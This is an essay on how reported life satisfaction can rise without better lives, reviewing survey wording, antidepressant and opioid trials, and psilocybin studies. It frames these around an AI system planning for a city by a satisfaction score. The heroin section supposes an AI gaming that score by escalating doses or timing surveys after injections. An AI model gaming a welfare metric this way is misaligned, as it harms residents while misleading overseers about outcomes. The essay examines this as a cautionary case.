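# Raising reported happiness directly: drugs, brain stimulation and AI companions as ways to satisfy a satisfaction score

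## How a satisfaction score can rise without a better life

Surveys measure happiness mostly by asking people questions such as "How satisfied are you with your life?" The answer, usually a number from 0 to 10, is called a satisfaction report. Better housing, steadier work and better health tend to raise satisfaction reports. An antidepressant, an opioid, an electrode in the brain or a chatbot that behaves like a friend can raise them too. These are called direct interventions because they act on a person's mood, brain or attachments without changing the person's living conditions. Some relieve real misery and some do harm, but satisfaction reports may rise in either case. This becomes a practical problem when a city, a ministry or an AI system uses the reports to choose between plans.

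Suppose a city asks an AI system for a ten-year plan, and the system proposes two. The housing plan builds new flats, repairs old ones and brings in jobs that people can reach without a two-hour commute. The mood plan leaves housing and jobs largely unchanged, but offers every adult a daily mood-lifting drug and an AI companion that is available at any hour and always responds warmly. Residents now rate their lives at 6.6 on average. The forecast average is 7.0 under the housing plan and 7.6 under the mood plan. If the city ranks the plans by this average, which is a satisfaction score, it will choose the mood plan.

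Whether that is a mistake depends on what the extra point reflects. Almost anyone would agree that a resident whom the drug lifts out of a long depression has a better life. The case is more doubtful for a resident who still has mould on the bedroom wall and has merely stopped minding it. A report-only shift is the part of a rise in reported satisfaction that matches no improvement in the person's life, and the score does not separate it from the rest of the rise.

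### A planner and an evaluator

Eric Drexler, writing from the Centre for the Governance of AI at Oxford, describes an AI system in which generative models propose many different plans, separate critics help to select one, and other agents carry it out in small steps. The part that proposes plans is the planner, and the part that scores them, whether human or machine, is the evaluator. Drexler considers this separation safer because people can read the plans before anyone acts on them and because the evaluators are diverse and independent of one another. That independence offers less protection if every evaluator relies on the same number.

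There are decent reasons why evaluators might rely on a satisfaction score. Most people can judge a new bus route, but hardly anyone can judge a description of a city where work, schooling and company all take forms that nobody has lived with. An evaluator can still ask how satisfied the residents would say they were, a question that makes sense for any outcome. By asking this, the evaluator defers to the residents and can compare very different plans on one scale.

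It also fits data that governments already have. By 2023, close to 90% of the countries in the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, collected life-satisfaction data in national household surveys, according to the OECD's *Measuring subjective well-being* (2025). British guidance encourages officials to assess the costs and benefits of policies by their effect on life satisfaction (Prati and Senik, *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?*, 2026). Some researchers want AI systems to use such measures too. *Positive AI*, by van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2024), reviews a growing literature that proposes that algorithms optimise wellbeing.

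A rough prototype of a machine evaluator exists. *Happiness*, a section of an online textbook on AI safety, describes a model that researchers trained on people's ratings of how pleasant written scenarios were, so that it could estimate ratings for new ones. In one scenario, a train is heading for three people, and pulling a lever would divert it so that it hits only one. The model gives −4.6 for pulling the lever and −7.9 for leaving it alone. It gives −6 for touching a coin to the exposed prongs of a charger. A satisfaction score for city plans would also need descriptions of outcomes, people's answers, and a model that predicts those answers. However, models like this one work only in narrow domains, and pleasantness is not the same as satisfaction with life.

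No government today chooses policies by satisfaction score alone. The OECD treats people's evaluations of their lives as one component of well-being, alongside income, health, safety and social connections, and it describes officials using satisfaction data to supplement ordinary cost-benefit analysis. The city that ranks plans only by the score is an extreme case, useful for showing the effects of the score when no other measure constrains the choice.

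The example doesn't depend on fraud. The residents under the mood plan answer sincerely, the statisticians count honestly, and the forecast is correct. Anonymous questionnaires, bigger samples and outside auditors would all confirm the 7.6.

### What the questions ask

Official surveys now share a wording that comes from the OECD's *Core and extended survey modules* (2025): "Overall, how satisfied are you with life as a whole these days?" Answers run from 0 ("not at all satisfied") to 10 ("completely satisfied"). The guidance for interviewers explains that the question is meant to capture a considered judgement of the person's life, not their emotional state at that moment. It also advises survey designers to put the question near the beginning, away from anything likely to stir strong feelings or frame the answer, such as questions about health or household money. This advice implies that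 the questions around it can influence the answer.

Psychologists often use a longer questionnaire, published by Ed Diener and three colleagues in 1985, that takes about a minute. According to Diener's page at the University of Illinois, it is designed to measure "global cognitive judgments" of satisfaction with one's life. The *Satisfaction with Life Scale* (2024) consists of five statements. Respondents rate their agreement with each from 1 to 7, so totals run from 5 to 35. A total of 20 is neutral, 21 to 25 is "slightly satisfied", and 31 or more is "extremely satisfied". Three of the statements are broad verdicts that the person is satisfied with their life, that it is close to their ideal, and that they would change almost nothing if they lived it over. The other two refer more to facts, stating that the conditions of the person's life are excellent and that they have so far got the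 important things they want.

Someone who answers 4 throughout has a total of 20. If a drug raises each of the three verdicts by two steps and leaves the two factual statements alone, the total becomes 26, and the person moves from neutral to "satisfied" while reporting no change in their conditions or in what they have obtained. An evaluator could spot this only by looking at the separate answers. Even those are a weak safeguard, since a person in a better mood may well call the same living conditions excellent.

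Affect, which is how good or bad a person feels at the moment, needs its own questions. In the OECD module, people rate, again from 0 to 10, how much of the previous day they felt happy, worried, calm or sad. A single day is weak evidence about any one person, so the OECD's guidance is to use these questions only in surveys of at least 2,000 people. Affect and life satisfaction usually go together, but a new parent may feel miserable for a day and still be very satisfied with their life.

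### What moves an answer

The satisfaction score a person gives depends on how satisfied they are and on how they turn that satisfaction into a number. How satisfied they are depends in turn on the conditions of their life, their mood and what they have come to expect. The housing plan changes conditions, while the drug changes mood. Under either plan, people's expectations and the way they turn satisfaction into a number can also shift without anyone intending it.

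Diener, Inglehart and Tay reviewed the evidence in *Theory and validity of life satisfaction scales* and concluded that the scales stay stable when circumstances stay the same and move when circumstances change. Differences between nations in average satisfaction also go with differences in objective conditions. But all of this evidence comes from populations in which few people have had their mood deliberately raised to improve a survey average. If that became common, scores could rise without any improvement in people's circumstances.

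The influence of mood on reported life satisfaction is more contested than textbooks used to suggest. In *Mood, misattribution, and judgments of well-being* (1983), the psychologists Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore had 61 undergraduates describe a recent happy or sad event in vivid detail and then judge their lives. In another experiment, they interviewed 84 people on sunny or rainy days, relying on the weather to vary their mood. Both experiments seemed to show that mood affects how people judge their lives, and Schwarz and Fritz Strack later argued in *Reports of subjective well-being* that momentary feelings may override other relevant information. The weather result has not held up. Data Colada, a blog that re-examines published findings, judges the existing data overwhelmingly inconsistent with an effect of the day's weather on reported life satisfaction, though it adds that this does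 not refute the underlying theory. Attempts to repeat the mood experiments with larger groups have mostly found small effects or none.

So a passing good mood probably does little to a satisfaction report. This should reassure survey designers more than the city, because a drug taken every morning for a year can change mood for much longer. Only the individual cases can show how much a lasting change in mood affects people's judgement of their lives as a whole.

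The standard of comparison is the hardest of the three to observe. Prati and Senik begin from the Easterlin paradox, the finding that average life satisfaction in many countries stays flat over decades of economic growth. One explanation is that people get used to what they have and are no more satisfied, so *s* stays the same. Another is rescaling, in which people are more satisfied but grade more severely because a 10 now stands for a better life than it used to. In that case, *R* changes. Ukrainians gave about the same average answer in 2023 as in 2018, although Russia had launched a full-scale invasion in between. Prati and Senik compare current answers with people's ratings of their own past, and on their corrected index the war seriously damaged Ukrainians' satisfaction. The correction relies on memory, though they try to allow for its errors, and they concede that no study has definitively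 separated the two explanations.

Within a few years, residents get used to good new flats and judge them against a higher standard. Prati and Senik cite a study of people who had applied to a migration lottery in New Zealand. The winners' real incomes rose substantially, and they placed themselves higher than before they had moved, yet they did not report higher well-being than the losers. A housing plan could therefore do people a great deal of good and barely raise the score. An intervention that keeps acting on mood may be less affected by rising standards, provided its own effect does not fade. It would then have an advantage over the housing plan in the score for a reason unrelated to how much good it does.

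### Liking, wanting and getting used to things

Liking is the pleasure an experience gives, and wanting is the drive to seek it again. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) describes how one can change without the other. Rats that had lost 98 to 99% of the dopamine in the relevant brain regions no longer ate, drank or pursued any reward, yet they made the normal facial expressions of enjoyment when experimenters put a sweet solution into their mouths. Stimulating the dopamine system made rats work harder for food, but they showed no sign of enjoying it more. In people with addictions, wanting can grow while liking stays level or falls. Repeatedly returning to something is therefore poor evidence that it makes a person happy.

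Tolerance means that a repeated dose has less and less effect. A hedonic set point is the mood a person tends to return to after good or bad events. Most researchers also see a set point in life-satisfaction data, though Fabian argues in *Adaptation or Scale-Norming?* that people may instead be interpreting the scale differently after a shock, which is the rescaling problem. Tolerance and set points both undermine the plan to raise mood, since a drug that raises reported happiness in the first month may do nothing by the twelfth.

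Wireheading here means stimulating a person's reward circuit directly. AISafety.info, an introductory site on AI safety, compares it to reaching into someone's head and turning up a counter that records how satisfied they are. AI researchers also use the word for an AI tampering with its own reward, which is a separate problem.

### Whether the life is better

Philosophers have several accounts of what makes a life go well for the person living it, and the accounts disagree about the mood plan.

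Hedonists hold that only pleasure and the absence of pain make a life better. On this view, if the drug and the companion make people feel better over their whole lives, even after counting tolerance and withdrawal, those lives are better. The mould on the wall matters only because of the discomfort it causes. A hedonist can still distrust the satisfaction score, because people's judgements of their lives only indirectly measure how they feel from hour to hour.

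On a life-satisfaction theory, a life goes well when the person judges it favourably by their own standards. The blog Replication Index contrasts this with hedonism, noting that measures of affect are based on the assumption that feelings are what count, while a life-satisfaction question lets each respondent apply their own conception of the good life. This theory comes closest to justifying the score. But if a direct intervention has changed the person's standards along with their mood, it is unclear whether their judgement from before or after the change should count. Some versions of the theory therefore count a judgement only if the person is well informed and has reached it freely.

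Desire theories say that a life improves as the person gets what they want. The mood plan does not give a dry flat and a job to residents who wanted them, however content they become, but it does satisfy residents who wanted above all to stop feeling wretched. The theory needs a way to discount cravings that the intervention itself has produced. Otherwise, an addictive drug would count as improving a life by satisfying the desires it created.

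Objective-list theories hold that certain things are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them. *Happiness* gives friendship, knowledge, achievement and aesthetic experience as examples, and the list usually includes happiness itself. It suggests that a life devoted to one's community may be better than one spent counting blades of grass, even if the grass-counter is happier. Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary device that supplies any experience on request, appeals to a similar intuition. On this view, the mood plan provides one good and neglects most of the others, and it is an open question whether an AI friend provides friendship at all. Autonomy plausibly belongs on the list too, and if it does, imposing an experience on someone would rarely make their life better. The textbook also records the objection that once happiness and autonomy determine what else can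 count as good, the list may no longer contain a real variety of goods.

Researchers therefore cannot identify a report-only shift from the data alone. If reported satisfaction rises by one point and affect improves but nothing else does, a hedonist will say that lives have improved. A defender of objective lists will say that they have improved in one respect and will ask about the other goods on the list. Defenders of all four theories can agree on which facts they would need.

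### Four questions for every case

Judging any direct intervention, from a pill to a chatbot, requires evidence on whether reported satisfaction rises and whether the rise lasts. It also requires evidence on what else changes in the person's life and whether the person would endorse the change, both before and after it.

Satisfied users' answers aren't enough to show that an intervention raises reported happiness. Depressed people often recover somewhat without treatment, people who expect a drug to help tend to feel helped, and people who get nothing from an app delete it and drop out of the survey. Researchers usually address these problems with a comparison group, but some interventions have never been tested against one.

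How long a rise in the score lasts matters because an evaluator forecasting the score has to pick a date. The words "these days" in the survey question don't specify a period, so the evaluator could predict the answer for next week or for ten years from now, and tolerance may make the two very different. Van der Maden and colleagues note that wellbeing changes slowly while AI systems are optimised in quick cycles, which makes the earlier date tempting.

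Showing that the rest of a person's life has changed requires evidence other than satisfaction scores. The OECD offers separate questions about satisfaction with areas such as health, relationships and work, and it distinguishes being satisfied with one's health from reporting good health. A drug that lifts general mood might raise all these satisfaction answers together. Hours worked, friends seen, illnesses and deaths are harder to change by lifting mood. They can also show a benefit that the score understates, as when someone who has recovered from depression goes back to work and starts answering the phone.

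The person has to endorse the change both before and after it, because neither judgement is reliable alone. Someone with severe depression may refuse a treatment that would help because the illness makes help seem impossible. Someone on a drug that makes them judge everything more favourably may approve of the drug because of that effect. Agreement before and after is good evidence, although not proof, that the person is better off by their own standards. The hardest case is someone who would have said no beforehand and says yes now. They may have learned something about what their life could be like, or the intervention may have altered their ability to judge it, and their score on a scale from 0 to 10 would be the same in both cases.

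## Antidepressants and opioids taken every day

Daily mood drugs are already ordinary medicine. In *Antidepressants and health-related quality of life (HRQoL) for patients with depression*, Almohammed, Alsalem and colleagues (2022) estimate from a household survey that about ten million American adults a year took an antidepressant for diagnosed depression between 2005 and 2015. Many of the city's residents already take mood drugs daily, and its mood plan would extend the practice to everyone. Opioids, such as morphine, oxycodone and heroin, lift mood faster and further than antidepressants, and they are the usual example of what goes wrong when someone tries to maximise happiness with a drug.

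### How SSRIs act

The most familiar antidepressants are the selective serotonin reuptake inhibitors (SSRIs), which include fluoxetine (Prozac), sertraline, paroxetine and escitalopram. Nerve cells signal to one another by releasing serotonin into the gap between them, and a transporter protein carries the serotonin back into the cell that released it. SSRIs block this transporter, so the serotonin stays in the gap longer.

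SSRIs start blocking the reuptake of serotonin within hours, but depression usually takes weeks to lift, and researchers still disagree about what happens in between. *Chronic escitalopram in healthy volunteers has specific effects on reinforcement sensitivity* (Langley, Armand and colleagues, 2023) cites a meta-analysis in which serotonin concentrations fell during the first week of treatment and rose over the next two, as well as evidence that connections in the brain begin to change only after two or three weeks. On one account, the drug first weakens a depressed person's tendency to dwell on bad news, and mood improves later. SSRIs such as sertraline don't produce a rush, which is one reason they have no street market.

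### Symptoms after eight weeks

The evidence is strongest for the first weeks of treating depression. Cipriani, Furukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Comparative efficacy and acceptability of 21 antidepressant drugs for the acute treatment*, pooled 522 double-blind trials with 116,477 adult patients, most of them with moderate to severe depression. The median trial lasted eight weeks. Patients counted as responders if an observer's rating of their symptoms fell by at least half, and every drug had a higher response rate than placebo. Compared with placebo, the odds of responding were 1.37 times as high on reboxetine, the weakest drug, and 2.13 times as high on amitriptyline, the strongest (neither is an SSRI). If 35 in 100 patients respond to placebo, about 42 would respond to reboxetine and 53 to amitriptyline.

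The average advantage on the symptom scales was 0.30 standard deviations. If scores are normally distributed, a random patient on the drug would do better than a random patient on placebo about 58% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect. *Selective serotonin reuptake inhibitors versus placebo in patients with major depressive disorder* (2017), a review of SSRIs alone, found similar results. Across 70 trials, SSRIs cut the risk of not responding by about 17%.

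Drug companies paid for 78% of the trials in the 2018 analysis. Cipriani and colleagues found no substantial difference between the results of these trials and the rest, though there were few independent trials to compare. Small, old trials gave larger effects than big, recent ones, which may be a sign of bias. But the analysis could also make the drugs look worse than they are, because patients who quit in the first weeks, before the drug has had time to work, are often counted with their poor early scores.

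In these trials, an observer rates symptoms such as low mood, guilt and broken sleep. A patient can improve a good deal on such a scale without anyone asking how satisfied they are with their life.

### Quality of life, over weeks and over years

Quality-of-life questionnaires come closer to a satisfaction report because patients usually fill them in themselves. In *Antidepressants and quality of life in patients with major depressive disorder*, Wiesinger, Kremer and colleagues (2023) pooled 46 placebo-controlled trials with 16,171 patients. Antidepressants improved quality of life by 0.22 standard deviations more than placebo, slightly less than the 0.27 advantage for symptoms in almost the same set of trials. The quality-of-life advantage was only 0.11 in the trials with a low risk of bias.

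Trials with a large effect on symptoms also tended to have a large effect on quality of life, with a correlation of 0.73. The most likely reason is that the two kinds of questionnaire cover many of the same things. Wiesinger and colleagues doubt that current quality-of-life measures add much to what symptom scales already measure. An evaluator that used one to check the other would largely be counting the same information twice.

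Few of the trials measured satisfaction. The 2017 review of SSRIs found only six that measured quality of life. In one of them, patients completed a short questionnaire on enjoyment and satisfaction. Scores rose by about 11.4 points on either of two doses of paroxetine and by 5.3 on placebo, so nearly half of the rise would have happened without the drug. Patients differed widely, so the remaining 6 points or so amount to roughly a third of a standard deviation.

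The evidence is much worse for longer periods. Almohammed and colleagues followed Americans with depression for two years, using a 12-question health survey whose mental score averages about 50 in the general population. Scores rose by 1.28 points among antidepressant users (from 41.0 to 42.3) and by 1.13 points among non-users (from 43.4 to 44.5). The difference between these gains was not statistically significant, either before (p = 0.53) or after adjusting for age, sex, race, marital status, income and insurance.

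Almohammed and colleagues conclude that antidepressants do not continue to improve quality of life over time. Their data can't show that the benefit wears off. Patients were not randomly assigned to treatment, users started out with worse mental health, and the survey has no information on how severe each person's depression was. It also includes people regardless of when they first fell ill, so many users may have been on their drug for years before the first interview. The comparison tests whether users keep improving faster than non-users, so it would miss a lasting improvement that happened before that interview. If an SSRI raised someone's score from 30 to 42 in 2003 and kept it there, a survey starting in 2005 would show no improvement for that person.

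Most long randomised trials use the design that Kishi, Ikuta and colleagues (2022) required for their review of maintenance treatment, *Antidepressants for the treatment of adults with major depressive disorder*. Every patient first takes the drug, and those who stabilise then either continue or switch to placebo, without knowing which. In the trials of this type that measured quality of life, Wiesinger and colleagues found a larger advantage, 0.38 standard deviations, but withdrawal symptoms in the patients who switched could account for part of it, and none of those trials had a low risk of bias. The design also leaves out everyone whom the drug didn't help. The results can help a doctor decide whether a recovered patient should stop, but they don't show a planner how five years of SSRIs affect satisfaction compared with never having started.

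### Healthy people

The mood plan gives its drug to every adult, and most adults are not depressed. The trials on patients are weak evidence of how the drug would affect adults without depression, because relieving an illness may be quite different from improving an ordinary mood.

In one double-blind experiment, researchers gave 51 healthy volunteers either 20 mg of paroxetine a day or a placebo for four weeks. None of the volunteers or their parents, siblings or children had a history of psychiatric disorder. Those on paroxetine reported less negative affect, including less hostility, than those on placebo, and the reduction was greater in people with more of the drug in their blood. Positive affect did not rise. The researchers also filmed the volunteers solving puzzles in pairs. After a week, those on paroxetine were more cooperative, making more suggestions and giving fewer orders, but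 by the fourth week the two groups no longer differed.

So in a small, young sample, paroxetine reduced bad feeling but did not increase good feeling. A single dose of a related drug, citalopram, may even change behaviour without changing mood. In *Effect of acute citalopram on self-referential emotional processing and social cognition*, healthy volunteers who took it cooperated more often in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, but their mood stayed the same. People who live with someone taking the drug might well notice a benefit that would not show up in a satisfaction survey.

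To study learning, Langley and colleagues gave 32 healthy volunteers 20 mg of escitalopram a day and 34 a placebo, for 26 days on average, and then ran many tests. In one, volunteers chose repeatedly between options, received feedback that was usually but not always right, and had to notice when the better option changed. The groups did not differ on simple measures such as the number of errors. The researchers then fitted a mathematical model to each person's sequence of choices. Reinforcement sensitivity, the parameter that describes how strongly past rewards and punishments affect the next choice, was 2.77 lower in the escitalopram group, with a 90% interval from −5.29 to −0.40. In a second task, volunteers on escitalopram were less likely to repeat a choice that had just been rewarded.

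Memory, attention and self-control were unaffected. The only difference on the questionnaires, which covered depression and anxiety among other things, was that volunteers on escitalopram reported more trouble reaching orgasm, by 0.68 standard deviations. Langley and colleagues suggest that reduced reinforcement sensitivity may explain the flattened feelings that patients describe. This is plausible, but they found that past rewards guided volunteers' choices less and did not directly measure whether volunteers enjoyed rewards less. In *Computational modelling and neural correlates of reinforcement learning following three-week escitalopram* (2025), a brain-scanning experiment of the same design with 64 volunteers, the drug reduced learning from punishment, and an area at the side of the brain was less active when volunteers were working for rewards. Three weeks of escitalopram therefore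 changed how these people responded to rewards and punishments without changing their answers about mood.

### Emotional blunting

Patients describe the flattening in similar terms. They say they no longer cry, that they know they should be pleased about something but aren't, or that people they cared about no longer matter much to them. Christensen, Ren and Fagiolini (2022), in *Emotional blunting in patients with depression. Part I*, define emotional blunting as an inability to feel positive or negative emotions, detachment, or reduced emotional responsiveness. It overlaps with anhedonia, the loss of pleasure that is a core symptom of depression, but it also dulls unpleasant feelings.

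The standard instrument for measuring emotional blunting is the Oxford Depression Questionnaire, in which patients rate statements about reduced positive feeling, a general reduction in feeling, detachment from other people and not caring. Those on medication also say whether they think the drug is responsible. Many surveys use a single screening question instead. Ma, Cai and Wang (2021) point out in *Emotional Blunting in Patients With Major Depressive Disorder* that emotional blunting has no agreed clinical definition or cause, though higher doses seem more likely to produce it.

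Most estimates of how many antidepressant users have emotional blunting range from about 40% to over 60%, according to *Emotional Blunting During Antidepressant Treatment* (2026), a review for clinicians. One survey of 1,829 users gave about 60%, and a later international survey of 953 people gave 71%. Both relied on people who chose to take part, and people with a complaint about a drug are more likely to fill in a questionnaire about its side effects. Few prospective trials have been designed to measure blunting, so the true figure might be a good deal lower. *Emotional blunting in patients with depression. Part IV* cites a study of 316 patients in which 35% had stopped treatment because of blunting.

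Blunting could still accompany a higher score. Suppose that before treatment a patient rates the previous day at 5 for happiness, 8 for worry and 7 for sadness. Happiness minus the average of worry and sadness is −2.5. After two months on an SSRI, worry and sadness have both fallen to 3 and happiness has slipped to 4. The balance is now +1, a gain of 3.5 points, even though the patient feels less happiness than before. The patient may well also sincerely rate life as a whole higher, because the distress was the worst thing in it. A second patient whose happiness had risen to 7 would have recovered more fully and would score higher than the first, but the first patient's overall gain would not show that their happiness had fallen.

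Satisfaction rises because the drug relieves distress, not because it blunts emotion. Blunting is sometimes a side effect, and patients mostly dislike it. A third of one sample disliked it enough to give up a medicine. It becomes a way of gaming the score only if a planner finds a dose at which relief raises the average answer more than blunting lowers it, and then gives that dose to people who had little distress to relieve.

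A common reply is that depression causes the flatness, and the drug is blamed for a symptom it has failed to remove. In support of this, Goodwin, Price and colleagues (2017), in *Emotional blunting with antidepressant treatments*, surveyed 669 depressed patients on medication. Almost half reported blunting, and those with more remaining depression had higher blunting scores. Christensen and colleagues surveyed patients who were depressed and patients in remission, and Kikuchi, Iga and colleagues (2024), in *A web‐based survey on the occurrence of emotional blunting in patients*, set out to compare blunting with current depression among Japanese patients. But each survey took place at a single point in time, so a correlation could arise because depression causes blunting, because blunting makes people feel more depressed, or because the two questionnaires overlap. Some of the researchers on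 the Christensen and Kikuchi surveys work for companies that sell antidepressants.

The findings on escitalopram and learning are the best available evidence that the drug itself contributes to blunting, because they come from healthy volunteers, who have no residual depression. Those volunteers reported no change in mood, however. The link between dose and blunting also suggests a drug effect, but sicker patients tend to get higher doses. Blunting probably comes from the drug in some patients and from residual depression in others. A trial that measured blunting before, during and after treatment, with a placebo group throughout, would do much to show how common each cause is.

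### Why the effect of an opioid shrinks

Opioids activate the receptors that the body's own painkilling chemicals use. A first dose of heroin or oxycodone can dull pain, calm anxiety and produce intense pleasure within minutes, but tolerance develops with daily use.

Richard Solomon and John Corbit offered a general explanation in *An opponent-process theory of motivation* (1974). They argued that any strong feeling sets off an opposite reaction, the opponent process, which pulls mood back towards neutral. The first process starts and ends with its cause. The opponent process builds slowly, outlasts the cause, and grows stronger with repetition and weaker with disuse. At any moment, a person feels the difference between the two. In one of their examples, novice parachutists are terrified during the jump and stunned after landing. With experience, the terror shrinks and a long elation follows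 the jump. For opioid users the feelings are reversed, so with repeated use the pleasure shrinks and the misery afterwards grows.

In the original theory, mood returns to neutral if enough time passes. *Drug addiction, dysregulation of reward, and allostasis* (2001), by George Koob and Michel Le Moal, argues that if the next dose comes before the opponent reaction has faded, each dose starts from a lower point than the last. In their account, the brain's reward systems become less responsive, its stress systems become more active, and the person's mood between doses keeps sinking. After a while, the drug mainly restores the mood they used to have without it.

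This example, with invented numbers, shows how the two ideas combine. Suppose a person's ordinary mood is 6 out of 10, and a dose each morning adds 3 points that fade evenly to nothing over the day. Each night the opponent reaction grows by 0.3 points and then loses a tenth of its strength. On day 31 the person doubles the dose, which doubles both the lift and the nightly growth of the reaction.

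| Day | Lift from dose | Mood just before dose | Mood just after dose | Average over the day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 6.0 | 9.0 | 7.5 |
| 8 | 3 | 4.6 | 7.6 | 6.1 |
| 30 | 3 | 3.4 | 6.4 | 4.9 |
| 31 | 6 | 3.4 | 9.4 | 6.4 |
| 61 | 6 | 0.7 | 6.7 | 3.7 |

By the ninth day the average has dropped below the person's original mood. Doubling the dose restores the first day's pleasure, but a month later the person is much worse off than before. In this model, if the person took the original dose once a week instead of every day, the reaction would have time to fade, and mood just before each dose would settle only 0.3 points below normal.

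If the person stops taking the drug on day 61, their score averages 2.1 over the first week, compared with 3.7 if they continue. Over thirty days, stopping gives the higher average, 4.3 compared with about 3.6. An evaluator that compared the two plans by the next week's scores would keep the person on the drug, and it would make the same choice every week.

### What happens to people on opioids for a year

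No ethics committee would let researchers give healthy people heroin every day for a year to measure their satisfaction, so the nearest randomised evidence comes from trials on patients in pain. In the SPACE trial, which Erin Krebs and colleagues published in 2018, 240 patients at primary care clinics for American veterans took either opioids or other painkillers for twelve months. All had chronic back pain or arthritis of the hip or knee, and none was already taking opioids long term. At the end, pain interfered with daily life about as much in the opioid group (3.4 out of 10) as in the other group (3.3). Pain itself was slightly worse on opioids, at 4.0 against 3.5, and side effects were about twice as common.

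Patients in the trial knew which drug they were taking. People tend to expect opioids to be stronger, so this would, if anything, have helped the opioid group. That group reported slightly less anxiety, which fits with opioids' known effect on emotional distress, although most patients had little anxiety to begin with. The doses were moderate and supervised by doctors, so the results apply more to prescribed use than to a drug habit.

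In a newer trial, OPAL (2023), Caitlin Jones and colleagues gave 347 Australians with recent back or neck pain either a placebo or oxycodone combined with a drug to prevent constipation, for up to six weeks. At six weeks, the opioid group was in no less pain than the placebo group (2.8 out of 10, against 2.3). The treatment was short, and no comparable placebo-controlled trial has lasted years.

The evidence on pleasure comes from comparisons between groups of people who already use opioids. Garfield, Cotton and colleagues (2017) state their main finding in their title, *Evidence that anhedonia is a symptom of opioid dependence associated with recent use*. Garland, Froeliger and Howard (2015) studied patients with chronic pain on long-term opioids and found that those who misused their medicine had weaker bodily responses to pleasant pictures than those who took it as prescribed. Both results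 fit Koob and Le Moal's account. Neither rules out that people who already got little pleasure from life were more drawn to opioids, which is quite likely part of the explanation.

For people who are already dependent on opioids, a daily opioid can be one of the best treatments medicine offers. Methadone, a long-acting opioid, prevents withdrawal without producing much of a high. In a 2017 review of cohort studies, Luis Sordo and colleagues found about 11 deaths a year per 1,000 patients during methadone treatment and 36 per 1,000 after patients left it. Patients who stay in treatment differ from those who leave, so methadone may not account for the whole difference in death rates, but few doctors doubt that it accounts for much of it.

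### The AI that puts everyone on heroin

In a common AI safety example, an AI told to make people happy puts everyone on a heroin drip. People usually use the example to show that the instructions were bad. Whether the drip would actually raise a satisfaction score depends on when satisfaction is measured.

Opioids would probably raise the city's satisfaction score on the first day. Most people would feel wonderful after a safe first dose, apart from those who were being sick, and many would rate their lives higher. The survey question doesn't specify a date, so an evaluator could legitimately forecast the score for that day.

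After a year the plan probably fails. Tolerance would have removed most of the lift in mood, mood between doses would be well below where it started, and residents would have lost interest in much else. This is uncertain because what is known about the lives of heroin users comes from people who have to find the money, risk arrest and inject a powder of unknown strength. An AI running a city could remove much of the misery by supplying pure heroin free and on time. It could also raise the dose steadily or schedule the survey after the morning injection. On the invented figures above, residents surveyed just after the dose on day 61 would still report 6.7, above the 6 at which they began.

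A planner that understood tolerance would therefore not propose heroin to an evaluator that looks a year ahead. But the plan fails only because present opioids provoke a strong opposing reaction when people take them daily. The score does not penalize the drip itself. If chemists developed a compound with the same effect and no tolerance, the score would be 9 on the first day and 9 after ten years, and the plan would score higher than providing any amount of housing.

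Some people would accept that result. A hedonist who was sure that the pleasure would last, and that someone would keep the water running, would have no obvious reason to refuse. Anyone who still objects must be concerned about something other than the residents' mood that the average leaves out, such as their children, their friendships, what they would have wanted beforehand, or the fact that no one could leave anymore.

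### What a scorer would record and miss

SSRIs would raise a city's average satisfaction score very little. Suppose one resident in ten is depressed, treatment raises their satisfaction by the 0.22 standard deviations found for quality of life, and a standard deviation is about two points on the 0 to 10 scale. Each patient would gain 0.44 points on average, and the city average would rise by 0.04. The experiments on volunteers suggest that healthy residents who took the drug would be less irritable but no happier. No evidence from any antidepressant now on sale supports the mood plan's forecast that the average would rise by a full point to 7.6.

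The average of 0.04 would not show that some patients were able to go back to work instead of staying in bed because of the drug, while others got only the side effects. It also would not show the emotional blunting, sexual problems and reduced response to reward in people who never needed treatment, or whatever the residents' families gained from living with someone calmer.

With opioids, whether a survey recorded a rise or a fall in happiness, and how large a change, would depend on the survey's date and how long ago residents took their last dose. A yearly survey might detect the decline, but it wouldn't show why residents who feel so bad on the drug would feel even worse for the first weeks without it. It would also leave out residents who had died of an overdose. If the unhappiest residents were the most likely to overdose, their deaths would raise the city's average.

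## Psilocybin: one or two doses and a lasting report of change

Psilocybin is the compound that makes certain mushrooms hallucinogenic. A dose wears off in about six hours, yet some people who take it still report higher well-being months later. Tolerance builds up quickly with daily use, but researchers give only one or two doses, usually weeks apart. A planner that rejected daily heroin because its effect fades could not reject psilocybin for the same reason.

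### What the drug does and how a session runs

The body converts psilocybin into psilocin, which activates some of the brain's serotonin receptors, mainly the 2A type. People begin to notice effects after 20 to 30 minutes, and these are strongest during the first two hours. Many people see patterns or images, lose track of time, or feel that the boundary between themselves and the world has dissolved. Researchers call the blissful version of this feeling oceanic boundlessness. Some people are badly frightened for part of the session.

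*The effects of psilocybin on cognitive and emotional functions in healthy participants* (Rucker, Marwood and colleagues, 2022) describes how sessions ran at King's College London. Volunteers spent two hours preparing in a group with therapists. The next day, up to six of them swallowed their capsules at the same time and lay on separate beds behind curtains. The therapists encouraged them to wear eyeshades and earphones and to concentrate on their own experience. Each volunteer had a therapist available throughout, went home after six to eight hours, and returned the next day to talk about what had happened.

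It is unclear why a six-hour experience should still matter three months later. Kerr-Gaffney, Myrtle and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of psilocybin on personality, psychiatric symptoms, and values*, discuss the hypothesis that psychedelics weaken people's confidence in long-held beliefs, making them easier to revise. They note that researchers still need to test this against brain activity. If the hypothesis is right, the conversations before and after the session matter a good deal, because they may influence how those beliefs change.

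### Healthy volunteers who credited the session

Most modern research on healthy people follows the work of Roland Griffiths and his colleagues at Johns Hopkins University. In their first experiment, 36 adults who had never taken a hallucinogen received a high dose of psilocybin (30 mg for a person weighing 70 kg) in one session and the stimulant methylphenidate (Ritalin) in another. Methylphenidate served as a comparison because it also has noticeable effects. The researchers gave each volunteer about eight hours of preparation.

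*Mystical-type experiences occasioned by psilocybin mediate the attribution of personal meaning* (2008) reports that 14 months later, 58% of these volunteers ranked the session among the five most personally meaningful experiences of their lives, and 64% said it had increased their well-being or life satisfaction. But their scores on standard questionnaires about quality of life and personality were not significantly different from their scores before the experiment.

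These results can both be right. The volunteers were healthy and religiously active, so many may have started with high scores that had little room to rise, and 36 people are too few to reveal a small improvement. The session may also have changed something that the questionnaires didn't cover. Or the volunteers, looking back over the year, may have credited the session with whatever had gone well. By then all of them had taken psilocybin, so the researchers had no comparison group.

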